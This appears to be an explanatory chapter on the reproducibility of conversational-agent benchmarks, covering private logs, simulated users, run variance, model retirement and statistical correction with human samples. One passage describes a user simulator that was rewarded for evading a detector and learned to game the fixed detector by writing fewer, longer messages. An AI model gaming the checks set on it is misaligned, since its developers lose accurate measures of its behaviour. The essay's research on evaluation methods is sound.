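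Generated conversations have a different version of this problem. The generator usually receives the customer's goal before it writes anything, so nobody has to infer the goal from the text. But the text may not express that goal, as probably happened in some of the calls that Devanathan and colleagues generated from quality-control forms. Someone therefore has to compare the labels with the conversation in both kinds of test, and for a recorded phone call they also have to listen to the audio.

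## Can another team repeat the test and get the same result?

Suppose a shop reports that agent A resolves 70% of 500 recorded refund chats and agent B resolves 67%. To check this, a second team needs the chats, the agents and the scoring program. If it gets them, it can rerun the test and see whether the two scores match. It can also collect 500 new refund chats and see whether A still scores higher.

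A test can pass one of these checks and fail the others. The shop may reproduce its own scores perfectly even though nobody else can read the chats. A perfect rerun also doesn't show that A is the better agent. Suppose the agents' results differed on 75 chats, with only A succeeding on 45 and only B on 30. Rerunning the test could give A the same three-point lead every time. But 75 coin tosses produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time, so A may have led only because of which chats were in the set.

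| | Can others get the materials? | Does a rerun give the same score? | Does a fresh sample give the same conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded conversations | Rarely, because most logs are private | Nearly, while the model and judge remain available | Less reliably as users and their requests change |
| Live people | The instructions, but not the participants | Nobody can rerun it exactly | Usually for large differences, if recruitment is similar |
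| Simulated users | Usually, until a company retires the model | Roughly, with several points of variation | Usually for large differences, often not for small ones |

### Getting hold of recorded conversations

Outsiders can't check OpenAI's replays, because ChatGPT's logs are private. Even with a court's help, The New York Times struggled to obtain them for its copyright case against OpenAI, in which it wanted to find out whether ChatGPT had reproduced its articles. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025), the newspaper first asked for 120 million logs. OpenAI offered 20 million and said that anonymising them would take about 12 weeks. It then fought the demand for those too, arguing that 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case.

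The court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chat logs. A second judge upheld the order because the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and an existing protective order gave users enough privacy, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In March 2026 the court ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

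The two sides still disagree about what OpenAI delivered. In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to sanction OpenAI. *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI July 9 2026* alleges that the company deleted or compressed billions of conversations, replaced millions of the requested logs with others, and redacted the sample until it was unusable. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it complied with the order and had been protecting its users' privacy.

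These are one side's allegations in a copyright case, but a benchmark built from a company's logs could have the same faults. Replacing "millions" of logs would change at least a tenth of a 20-million-log sample. Outsiders also can't check whether a sample is random if the owner of the logs chose it.

### Public data that changes

Conversations can also disappear from a public set. WildChat's users agreed to publication, but if some change their minds and the publisher deletes their chats, the test changes. If ten people withdrew from the shop's set of 500, and A had resolved all ten of their chats and B none, A's lead would fall from three points to one. Ten random withdrawals would hardly matter, but people who had embarrassing or upsetting conversations are probably more likely to withdraw, and the agents may differ more on those conversations. If the shop had published each agent's result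 on each numbered chat, other teams could recalculate the old scores for the chats that remain.

Publishers also revise public tests to improve them. MultiWOZ's labels have been corrected repeatedly, for example, so a score on "MultiWOZ" means little without a version number. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models keep track of a user's changing requirements. Its public release replaced some of the original scenarios but kept the total at 490, so two teams could both report scores on 490 TurnFlow scenarios after running different tests. The paper keeps the original results in an appendix, so readers can at least see which scores can be compared.

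A team may also have the data but lack the right to run a given test on it. μ-Bench's licence, for example, allows tests of transcription but not of the agents that answer the calls.

Even a set that never changes becomes less representative as users' requests change. Suppose agent A beats agent B by nine points on writing requests and loses by three on requests for information. If users ask for each equally often, A leads by three points overall. If information later makes up three quarters of requests, the agents tie. A second team that samples the newer chats will fail to confirm A's lead, although neither team made a mistake.

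### Changing the simulated user

A test with simulated users avoids most of these problems, because its tasks contain nobody's private messages. But the language model that plays the user is part of the test. Seshadri and colleagues ran τ-bench with four different models as the shopper, three times each, and always used GPT-4o as the agent.

| Model playing the shopper | Agent's mean success rate | Standard deviation between runs, in points |
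|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 1.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | 3.5 |

The 8.9-point gap between the two Claude models is too large to blame on variation between runs, even considering that they scored highest and lowest of four. Sonnet 4.5 may follow the shopper's instructions better, or it may have seen τ-bench's tasks in training, and Seshadri and colleagues say they can't easily separate the two explanations. They also suggest that scores may be steadier when the same model plays both agent and shopper, since GPT-4o's scores varied least, but three runs are far too few to establish that.

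*HAS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that work alongside a user, reports an even wider range. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the success rate on 60 tasks ranged from 26.7% (16 tasks) to 40.0% (24 tasks) across four simulated users. The benchmark's main finding, that agents do better when the user takes part, held with all four simulated users.

Rankings can also stay the same when the simulator changes. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026), the models kept the same order when Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced GPT-5 as both simulated user and judge. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) argues instead that switching simulators can reorder models. It cites three studies, but one of them, by Seshadri and colleagues, tested only one agent and so can't show a change in ranking. Most likely, large differences between agents usually persist with a new simulator, while small ones often don't.

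### Running the same test twice

Scores vary between runs of the same test. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a small early difference can change the rest of a long task. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists other causes, including ambiguous instructions, time limits, and rules for retrying failed requests.

The largest measurements come from coding agents. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software problems. The same agent's success rate differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from word choice.

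An average score can also stay stable while individual results change from run to run. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times, and the agent's overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. But on 16 of the 32 combinations of task and simulated user, the agent passed in some runs and failed in others. The paper used a mid-range model to expose this kind of variation, so a very strong or very weak model would probably be more consistent.

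Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis in which detecting a two-point improvement on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench Verified takes about nine runs, and a one-point improvement about 36.

The choice of simulated user also affects this noise. If the standard deviations measured by Seshadri and colleagues are right, two equally good agents tested once each would differ by three points or more about 8% of the time with GPT-4o as the simulated user, and more than half the time with Sonnet 4.5.

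### How a three-point lead disappears

Suppose the shop now tests A and B on 200 refund tasks with a simulated shopper who always gives her order number in the first message. A resolves 140 and B resolves 134, a lead of three percentage points. A second team repeats the test with a simulated shopper who gives the number only when asked. A tends to guess which order she means and fails nine tasks it had passed before. B usually asks and fails three it had passed, so both now resolve 131.

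Changing the judge can have the same effect. Suppose the second team keeps the original conversations, but its LLM judge agrees with the shop's on only 94% of them, so 12 verdicts change for each agent. If the new judge fails nine conversations that A had passed and passes three that A had failed, A drops to 134. If B's 12 changes are split evenly between new passes and new failures, B stays at 134 and the two agents tie.

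TurnFlow reports figures for both changes. Chen and colleagues ran three models on the same 100 scenarios, using three different language models to simulate the user.

| Tested model | First simulator | Second simulator | Third simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANTH-O, from Anthropic | 43% | 43% | 44% |
| OAI-5.5, from OpenAI | 38% | 36% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34% | 33% | 33% |

The OpenAI model's lead over DeepSeek's falls from four scenarios to one, while the Anthropic model's lead over the OpenAI model doubles from five points to ten. The models' ranking never changes. Some of these changes may be variation between runs, since movements of four points are common in tests of this size. TurnFlow's simulated user relies less on a language model than most simulated users do. The model interprets the agent's reply and writes the user's message, but fixed rules decide what the user does next.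 This may be why the scores moved by at most four points, compared with nearly nine on τ-bench.

When Chen and colleagues changed the model that extracts evidence for the judge, 92% to 96% of the verdicts stayed the same. At that rate, about 20 to 39 of each model's verdicts would change on the full set of 490 scenarios. The top two models, Kimi-K3 and ANTH-O-4.6, passed 292 and 288 scenarios. Many of the changes would cancel out, but a lead of four scenarios is too small to show which model is better.

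### When a company retires the model

Most simulated users and judges run on their developers' servers, so a test that depends on one stops working when the developer retires it. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude Sonnet 3.5, one of the models in the original τ-bench experiments, but Anthropic had retired it in October 2025. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the two models that produced the lowest and highest success rates in their own experiment have since been retired too, Sonnet 3.7 on 19 February 2026 and Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026. For the agent, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, an unofficial list called *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026* gives a retirement date of 23 October 2026. Some cloud companies set their own schedules, so a few of these models may still be available elsewhere.

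The models used as judges can also be withdrawn. OpenAI plans to close GPT-5 and o3, which have both served as judges in the studies of replay, to outside developers on 11 December 2026. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for its main models. Anthropic promises 60 days, which is often less time than a journal takes to review a paper. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models for comparative studies, and it has promised to preserve the models and hopes to make them available again one day.

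Developers can also remove settings. Anthropic's latest interface no longer accepts a temperature, so a team can't copy an older test's "temperature 0", though Bjarnason and colleagues' findings suggest the team loses less control than it might expect. A simulator whose developer has published the model itself is safer, because other teams can keep a copy and run it for as long as they like.

Another way to get around retirement is to save the simulated user's messages and give them to every later model. This makes the test easy to repeat, but Chen and colleagues found that it also changes what the test measures. In scenarios where one model had passed and another had failed, giving the failing model the user messages from the passing model's conversation turned 45.8% of the failures into passes. Giving it the whole conversation up to the final reply turned 62.5% into passes. Giving the passing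 model the failing model's conversation turned more than half of the passes into failures.

When a model reused its own saved conversation, its verdict changed at most 3.6% of the time. This comparison is lenient, since some verdicts would also change in a new conversation. Still, some of the first model's success or failure clearly carries over through the saved messages. The average pass rates don't show this, because they were similar with replayed messages (35.0%) and with a responsive user (36.5%).

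### Repeating a test with people

Nobody can rerun a live test exactly, because the same participants would remember the tasks and new participants would be a different sample. But separate samples can agree fairly well, as Zhou and colleagues' groups of participants did on τ-bench.

To get similar results, another team would need to recruit similar participants. Seshadri and colleagues found most of theirs through Prolific, but the platform has few members in Nigeria, so they asked participants there to recruit others. A team that followed the same procedure could get a very different group, depending on whom the first few people knew. It would also need the original agent, but the May 2024 version of GPT-4o is no longer available, so the human part of the study is no easier to repeat than the simulated part.

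DateBench, a live test from November 2026, is even harder to repeat. It used 1,277 dating-app conversations whose participants hadn't consented, and its makers haven't published the prompts or code. Without the prompts, a second team can't test models under the same conditions. Publishing the conversations would expose the participants. Collecting a new sample the same way would repeat the ethical problem, and asking for consent first would probably change how people behave on a date. Other researchers therefore have no good way to check whether the results are accurate.

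### What to report

| Kind of test | What another team needs to know |
|---|---|
| Every test | Exact model versions and dates, all settings, the scoring program or the judge's full instructions, the number of runs and how far they varied, and the result for each item |
| Recorded conversations | Who the speakers were, when and where they spoke, what they consented to, the licence, every filter and redaction, how anyone transcribed the speech, the dataset's version and later deletions, and where each prefix ends |
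| Live people | How the team recruited, paid and screened participants, what it told them, the exact instructions and chat window, and how many conversations it discarded and why |
| Simulated users | The model and full prompt behind the user, the task files, the rule for ending a conversation, and scores with at least one other simulator |

A company that can't release its logs can still let a second team check them. The second team sends its scoring program, and the company runs it on the private conversations and returns only the totals. This doesn't show that the company sampled its logs fairly, so it should also publish the rule it used to choose them.

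Complete transcripts of tests with simulated users are worth publishing, even though no real customers took part. Once the models are retired, another team can't rerun the conversations, but it can still read them and score them with a different judge.

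## Combining recorded and generated conversations

A tester can combine recorded and generated conversations. Replay does this by having a new model continue a conversation that a person began. Other methods use real data to shape the human side of a generated conversation, or to correct the score afterwards.

| Method | What comes from real people | What a language model supplies |
|---|---|---|
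| Seeding scenarios from real cases | The outline of each case | Almost every message |
| Editing recorded dialogues | Most of the messages | The inserted messages |
| Training a simulated user on logs | Habits of wording and behaviour | Every user message in the test |
| Correcting simulated scores | Results on a small sample of tasks | Results on many more tasks |

### Seeding: PsychEval and Graph2Counsel

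Therapists can't publish their session transcripts freely, but they do publish case reports. In *PsychEval*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned 369 of these into a benchmark for AI counsellors. From each report, they extracted the client's history and problem, a plan for the whole course of therapy, and any short passages of dialogue the therapist had quoted. They then used language models such as GPT-5 to write 2,798 sessions, an average of 7.6 per client.

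The client's problem and the broad course of treatment are real, but the client's words are almost all generated, and the method lets the model infer details that the report leaves out. A therapist wrote the report already knowing how the case ended. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their reports contain too few clients who were acutely suicidal or strongly resisted therapy. An AI counsellor could therefore do well on PsychEval and still fail with a client who barely answers.

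The evidence for the quality of PsychEval's generated sessions comes from LLM judges. They scored the working relationship between counsellor and client at 7.26 in PsychEval and 4.66 in ESConv, the collection of recorded peer-support chats. PsychEval may well contain more skilful counselling, since ESConv's supporters weren't professional therapists. But its higher score doesn't show that its sessions resemble recorded conversations.

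*Graph2Counsel* (Mandal, Arnaout and colleagues, 2026) started from real therapy transcripts but kept even less of them. It reduced each transcript to a graph of how the client's thoughts, feelings and actions affected one another, for example that fear of judgment led to overthinking. Because the graphs contain no personal details, a model could invent several clients with different lives for each graph. This produced 760 sessions from 76 graphs. Four licensed clinicians ranked samples of these sessions as more authentic than sessions from three other generated collections, but didn't compare them with real sessions. All 76 graphs came from just six patients, so the set covers far fewer kinds of client than its size suggests.

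A shop could build a test from its complaints file in the same way, keeping each order, fault and outcome and letting a model write the messages. The test would cover problems that customers really have, but it couldn't show whether the agent understands how customers describe them.

### Editing: CoPrUS

Editing keeps more of the original wording. Steindl, Schäfer and Ludwig (2024) thought the dialogues in MultiWOZ were too smooth, because the crowd workers who wrote them almost never misunderstood each other. For *CoPrUS*, they picked 18% of the dialogues at random, nearly 1,900, and had a Llama model add two messages to each. In the first, the user misunderstands something, fails to understand it or asks a loosely related question. In the second, the system clears up the problem, and the original dialogue then continues.

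Suppose the agent tells Mei that her refund will go to her original payment method. The edited version might add a message asking what that means and a reply explaining that it is her credit card. Her next recorded message would follow unchanged. The goal, the labels and most of the words still come from people, although those people were acting out a booking. However, the added misunderstanding doesn't affect the rest of the conversation, which was recorded without it. A real customer who had misunderstood might have chosen the wrong option or given up.

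Steindl and colleagues also guessed how often the problems occur. They based the 18% on a study of spoken systems and assumed that 60% of the problems would be failures to understand, with the rest split evenly between the other two kinds.

Their quality check seems to have done little. A second language model scored each new message from 1 to 5, and the team used the first attempt that scored at least 4, or the best of ten if none did. People who rated a sample of the messages approved 32 of the 50 that the model had accepted and 33 of the 50 that it had rejected, so the model's approval did not predict theirs. Steindl and colleagues nevertheless call the agreement sufficiently good.

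Editing a dialogue lets a tester compare an agent's later replies in the original and edited versions. Any consistent difference must come from the added messages. For CoPrUS, Steindl and colleagues instead trained small models on each version and found almost no difference in ordinary performance. They didn't measure how well a model recovers from a misunderstanding.

### Training simulated users on chat logs

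*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) describes UserLM, a model that Microsoft researchers trained on 343,951 WildChat conversations to write the person's side of a chat. GPT-4o first summarised what each person wanted, leaving out the details. UserLM then learned to predict the person's opening message from the summary, and each later message from the summary and the conversation so far. It also learned to predict when the person would leave.

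UserLM reproduced several traits of human users that ordinary models lack. A program that detects machine-written text gave UserLM's opening messages an average score of 80 out of 100 for seeming human, compared with 90 for real people's messages and 3 for those of GPT-4o playing a user. UserLM was also much better than GPT-4o at predicting when a real person would end a conversation.

The team then simulated conversations in which UserLM or GPT-4o played a user who needed help with one of 65 mathematics or programming problems. GPT-4o always played the assistant.

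| | GPT-4o as the user | UserLM as the user |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: details revealed | 97.1% | 76.5% |
| Mathematics: problems solved | 85% | 46% |
| Programming: details revealed | 79.1% | 76.6% |
| Programming: problems solved | 70% | 63% |
| All problems solved | 74.6% | 57.4% |

Naous and colleagues conclude that more realistic users expose weaknesses in the assistant. That may be partly true, but UserLM left out almost a quarter of the details in the mathematics problems. Every detail was necessary, and no assistant can reliably solve a word problem with a number missing. In programming, where the two simulators revealed about the same amount, the score fell by only seven points. No people attempted the tasks, so nobody knows which simulator's score was closer to the score with real users. A lower score isn't necessarily more realistic, since GPT-5.2 did worse on τ-bench with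 UserLM than with people.

UserLM also added demands, such as a particular name for a function, in 44% of conversations. It probably learned to do this because the summaries used in its training left out details, so it had to invent some that suited a general goal. These inventions make open-ended chats more varied, but they can ruin a task with one correct outcome. If a simulated Mei asks for store credit instead, an agent that does what she asks will fail the database check.

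The team also had to suppress some behaviors UserLM had learned. During the set tasks, they prevented it from ending the conversation and discarded any message longer than 25 words, because long messages tended to reveal the whole problem. Real people do leave early and paste in whole problems, so these rules made the test easier to run but less realistic.

Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, tried to fix this with a second stage of training. They first trained their model, UserLM-2.0, to imitate logs, then rewarded it for conveying the whole task, stopping at the right time and evading a program that tries to detect simulated users. With a fixed detector, the simulator learned within 75 training steps to evade detection by writing fewer, longer messages, so the team retrained the detector every 25 steps.

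In the UserLM-2.0 evaluation, a conversation counts as valid if the simulator conveys at least 80% of the task, ends the conversation, avoids basic errors such as switching roles, and fools at least one of three detectors. UserLM-2.0 met these criteria in 46.2% of its conversations, a large improvement on the 14.1% for the best earlier simulator, but more than half still failed a fairly lenient test. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on task but fooled a detector in only 10.2% of conversations. UserLM-2.0's training data left out everyone who sent only one message, so it can't have learned from people who gave up after the first reply. Even valid conversations may give an assistant a different score from the one it would get with people.

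Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, used simulated users to train assistants rather than test them. They trained copies of a small assistant against different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the results. The copy trained with an ordinary role-playing model was no better than the original, winning 50.6% of comparisons. The copy trained with a simulator fitted to WildChat won 58.1%.

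The first copy had learned behavior that worked with its simulated partner but not with people. A developer who picks models by their scores with that kind of simulator could end up selecting for the same behavior. On WildBench, the gains were largest in creative writing and role-playing, and the team found no significant difference between the two copies in mathematics or coding. Giving the role-playing model a real person's opening message recovered part of the benefit. The copy trained that way beat the original on 59.9% of WildBench tasks, compared with 55.4% for the copy trained without the real opening and 68.4% for the one trained with the simulator fitted to logs. The last figure is probably inflated, because WildBench comes from the same source as those logs.

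### ConvApparel: reacting to an unfamiliar chatbot

A simulator trained on logs learns how people reacted to the chatbots in those logs, but a tester needs it to react to a new one as people would. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset built at Google to test whether simulators can do this. For the dataset, 897 paid participants shopped for clothes and shoes with a chatbot, producing 4,146 conversations and 14,736 turns. Each participant received four tasks, such as finding footwear, and instructions to shop as if for themselves and stop whenever they liked. The chatbot answered each message with text and up to 12 products.

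About one task in five went to a deliberately bad chatbot. Its instructions were to misread keywords slightly, dwell on the shopper's least important requirement and add irrelevant facts. Its product search also used only part of the information about each item. Participants didn't know there were two chatbots, but according to Meshi and Goldman (2026), in a summary also called *ConvApparel*, they knew they were using a prototype that might work poorly. This may have made them more patient than ordinary shoppers.

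After each task, participants went back through the conversation and recorded how they had felt at each turn. They reported frustration more than twice as often with the bad chatbot (a rate of 0.16 against 0.06) and satisfaction less often (0.23 against 0.38).

The team compared three simulated shoppers, all based on Google's Gemini models. The first had only written instructions, such as to keep its messages short and leave if annoyed. The second also saw the three most similar real conversations before each message. For the third, the team fine-tuned the model, training it further on the real conversations to predict what the shoppers wrote. Each simulator held 300 conversations with each chatbot.

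In the most demanding test, the second and third simulators had access only to real conversations with the good chatbot, and then talked to the bad one. The table shows how much each simulator's behaviour differed from that of people who had used the bad chatbot, measured by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 80% of people have left by the third turn but only 10% of simulated shoppers have, the statistic is at least 0.7.

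| Behaviour with the bad chatbot | Instructions only | Real examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.872 | 0.649 | 0.436 |
| Words written | 0.755 | 0.557 | 0.154 |
| Turns with a question | 0.333 | 0.083 | 0.055 |
| Accepting a recommendation | 0.201 | 0.102 | 0.015 |
| Rejecting a recommendation | 0.115 | 0.028 | 0.088 |
| Greetings and thanks | 0.068 | 0.147 | 0.177 |

The simulator with only instructions stayed polite and patient. The one with real examples was closer to people on 10 of 11 measures, and the fine-tuned one on 9. This is good evidence that a simulator can learn something from real data about how people react, beyond how they reacted to one particular chatbot. The gaps between the simulators and people are still large. For comparison, two random groups of human conversations with the good chatbot differed by at most 0.095 on any measure.

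It is less clear whether real conversations work better as fine-tuning data or as examples. In the study's table, the fine-tuned simulator was closer to people than the one with examples on 8 of the 11 measures in this test, but the study's text says the reverse. A version fine-tuned on conversations with both chatbots did worse with the bad chatbot on eight measures than the version trained without that chatbot's conversations. Extra relevant data shouldn't make a simulator worse, so some of these differences probably come from chance variation in training.

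Meshi and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell human conversations from simulated ones, and it was right 99% of the time. A simpler classifier that used only single words and word pairs was right 92% of the time. Fine-tuning the simulator hid the most obvious signs, and a classifier trained on the instructions-only simulator labeled about 96% of the fine-tuned simulator's conversations as human. A simulator that is easy to detect can still be useful, because its simulated shoppers may leave when real shoppers would, even if their vocabulary is odd.

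The evidence about simulated frustration is weaker, because an LLM judge inferred the frustration from the text. The judge's ratings of real conversations barely correlated with what participants said they had felt (about 0.17, where 1 would mean identical rankings). Human readers did no better. The study also used only two chatbots, one of them deliberately bad, so it can't show whether these simulators could rank two similar ones. Meshi and Goldman say it is still unclear how realistic a simulator must be to train a good chatbot.

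### Correcting simulated scores with a small human sample

A tester can also accept that the simulator is biased, measure the bias and subtract it. Suppose an agent succeeds on 72% of 1,000 tasks with simulated users. On another 100 tasks, chosen at random from the same pool, the tester tries both kinds of user, and the agent succeeds on 60% with people and 70% with simulated users. The simulated score is ten points too high on the paired tasks, so the tester lowers the main result by ten points:

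corrected score = simulated mean + mean of (human − simulated) on the paired tasks = 72% + (60% − 70%) = 62%

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites a 2023 article in *Science* by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues as its source. The correction removes the simulator's average bias however large it is, provided that the paired tasks are a random sample. Whether it saves any work with people depends on its variance:

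variance = var(S) / N + var(H − S) / n

S is the simulated result on a task, H is the human result, N is the number of tasks with only a simulated result, and n is the number of tasks with both. Without the simulator, the tester would average the n human results, and the variance of that average would be var(H) / n. The correction therefore helps only if human and simulated results tend to agree task by task.

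In the example, using people alone gives 60% with a standard error of 4.9 points. The corrected score is 62% in every row below, but its precision varies greatly:

| Paired tasks where the two results differ | Standard error of the corrected score | Number of human conversations that would be as precise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 3.3 points | 218 |
| 20 of 100 | 4.6 points | 114 |
| 46 of 100 | 6.9 points | 51 |

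The last row shows what the tester would expect if human and simulated results were unrelated. In that case, adding 1,100 simulated conversations would make the estimate worse than ignoring them. At about 23 disagreements, adding them would make the estimate neither better nor worse.

More generally, the correction saves human effort only if the correlation between human results (H) and simulated results (S) is above (1 + n/N) × sd(S) / (2 × sd(H)), where sd is the standard deviation. If the two standard deviations are equal and N is much larger than n, the correlation must exceed about 0.5.

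Even a perfect simulator can fall short of that. Suppose the agent's true success rate on each task is the same with people and simulated users, and that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally common. If each task were run once with a person and once with a simulated user, the results would have a correlation of only one third, because luck affects both. Averaging many simulated runs of each task removes the luck from the simulated side. With enough tasks, 100 human conversations would then be as informative as 150 without simulated data. The repetition is affordable because simulated conversations cost much less than human ones.

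A tester can also multiply the simulated results by a weight between 0 and 1 in both parts of the formula. If the simulator is uninformative, the best weight is close to zero and the estimate is roughly the human average.

For this correction, agreement on individual outcomes matters far more than agreement on the average success rate. *CUEing User Simulators* measures the two separately.

Researchers have begun to use the method on conversations, but mainly to correct automatic scoring. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) uses it with a human-checked sample to correct a program that extracts models' answers from dialogues. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026), a small model predicted the ratings users had given 68,371 replies, for about six dollars in total.

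Results from simulated users are likely to be less informative about human results than a judge's scores are. A judge scores the same conversation that the person rated, while a simulated user has a different conversation about the same task.

The correction also applies only to the agent and the people in the paired sample. If tests with simulated users overstate agent A's score by ten points, they may understate agent B's by two, so each agent needs its own human conversations. And if the people were paid to play customers, 62% is an estimate of how the agent would do with other paid participants.
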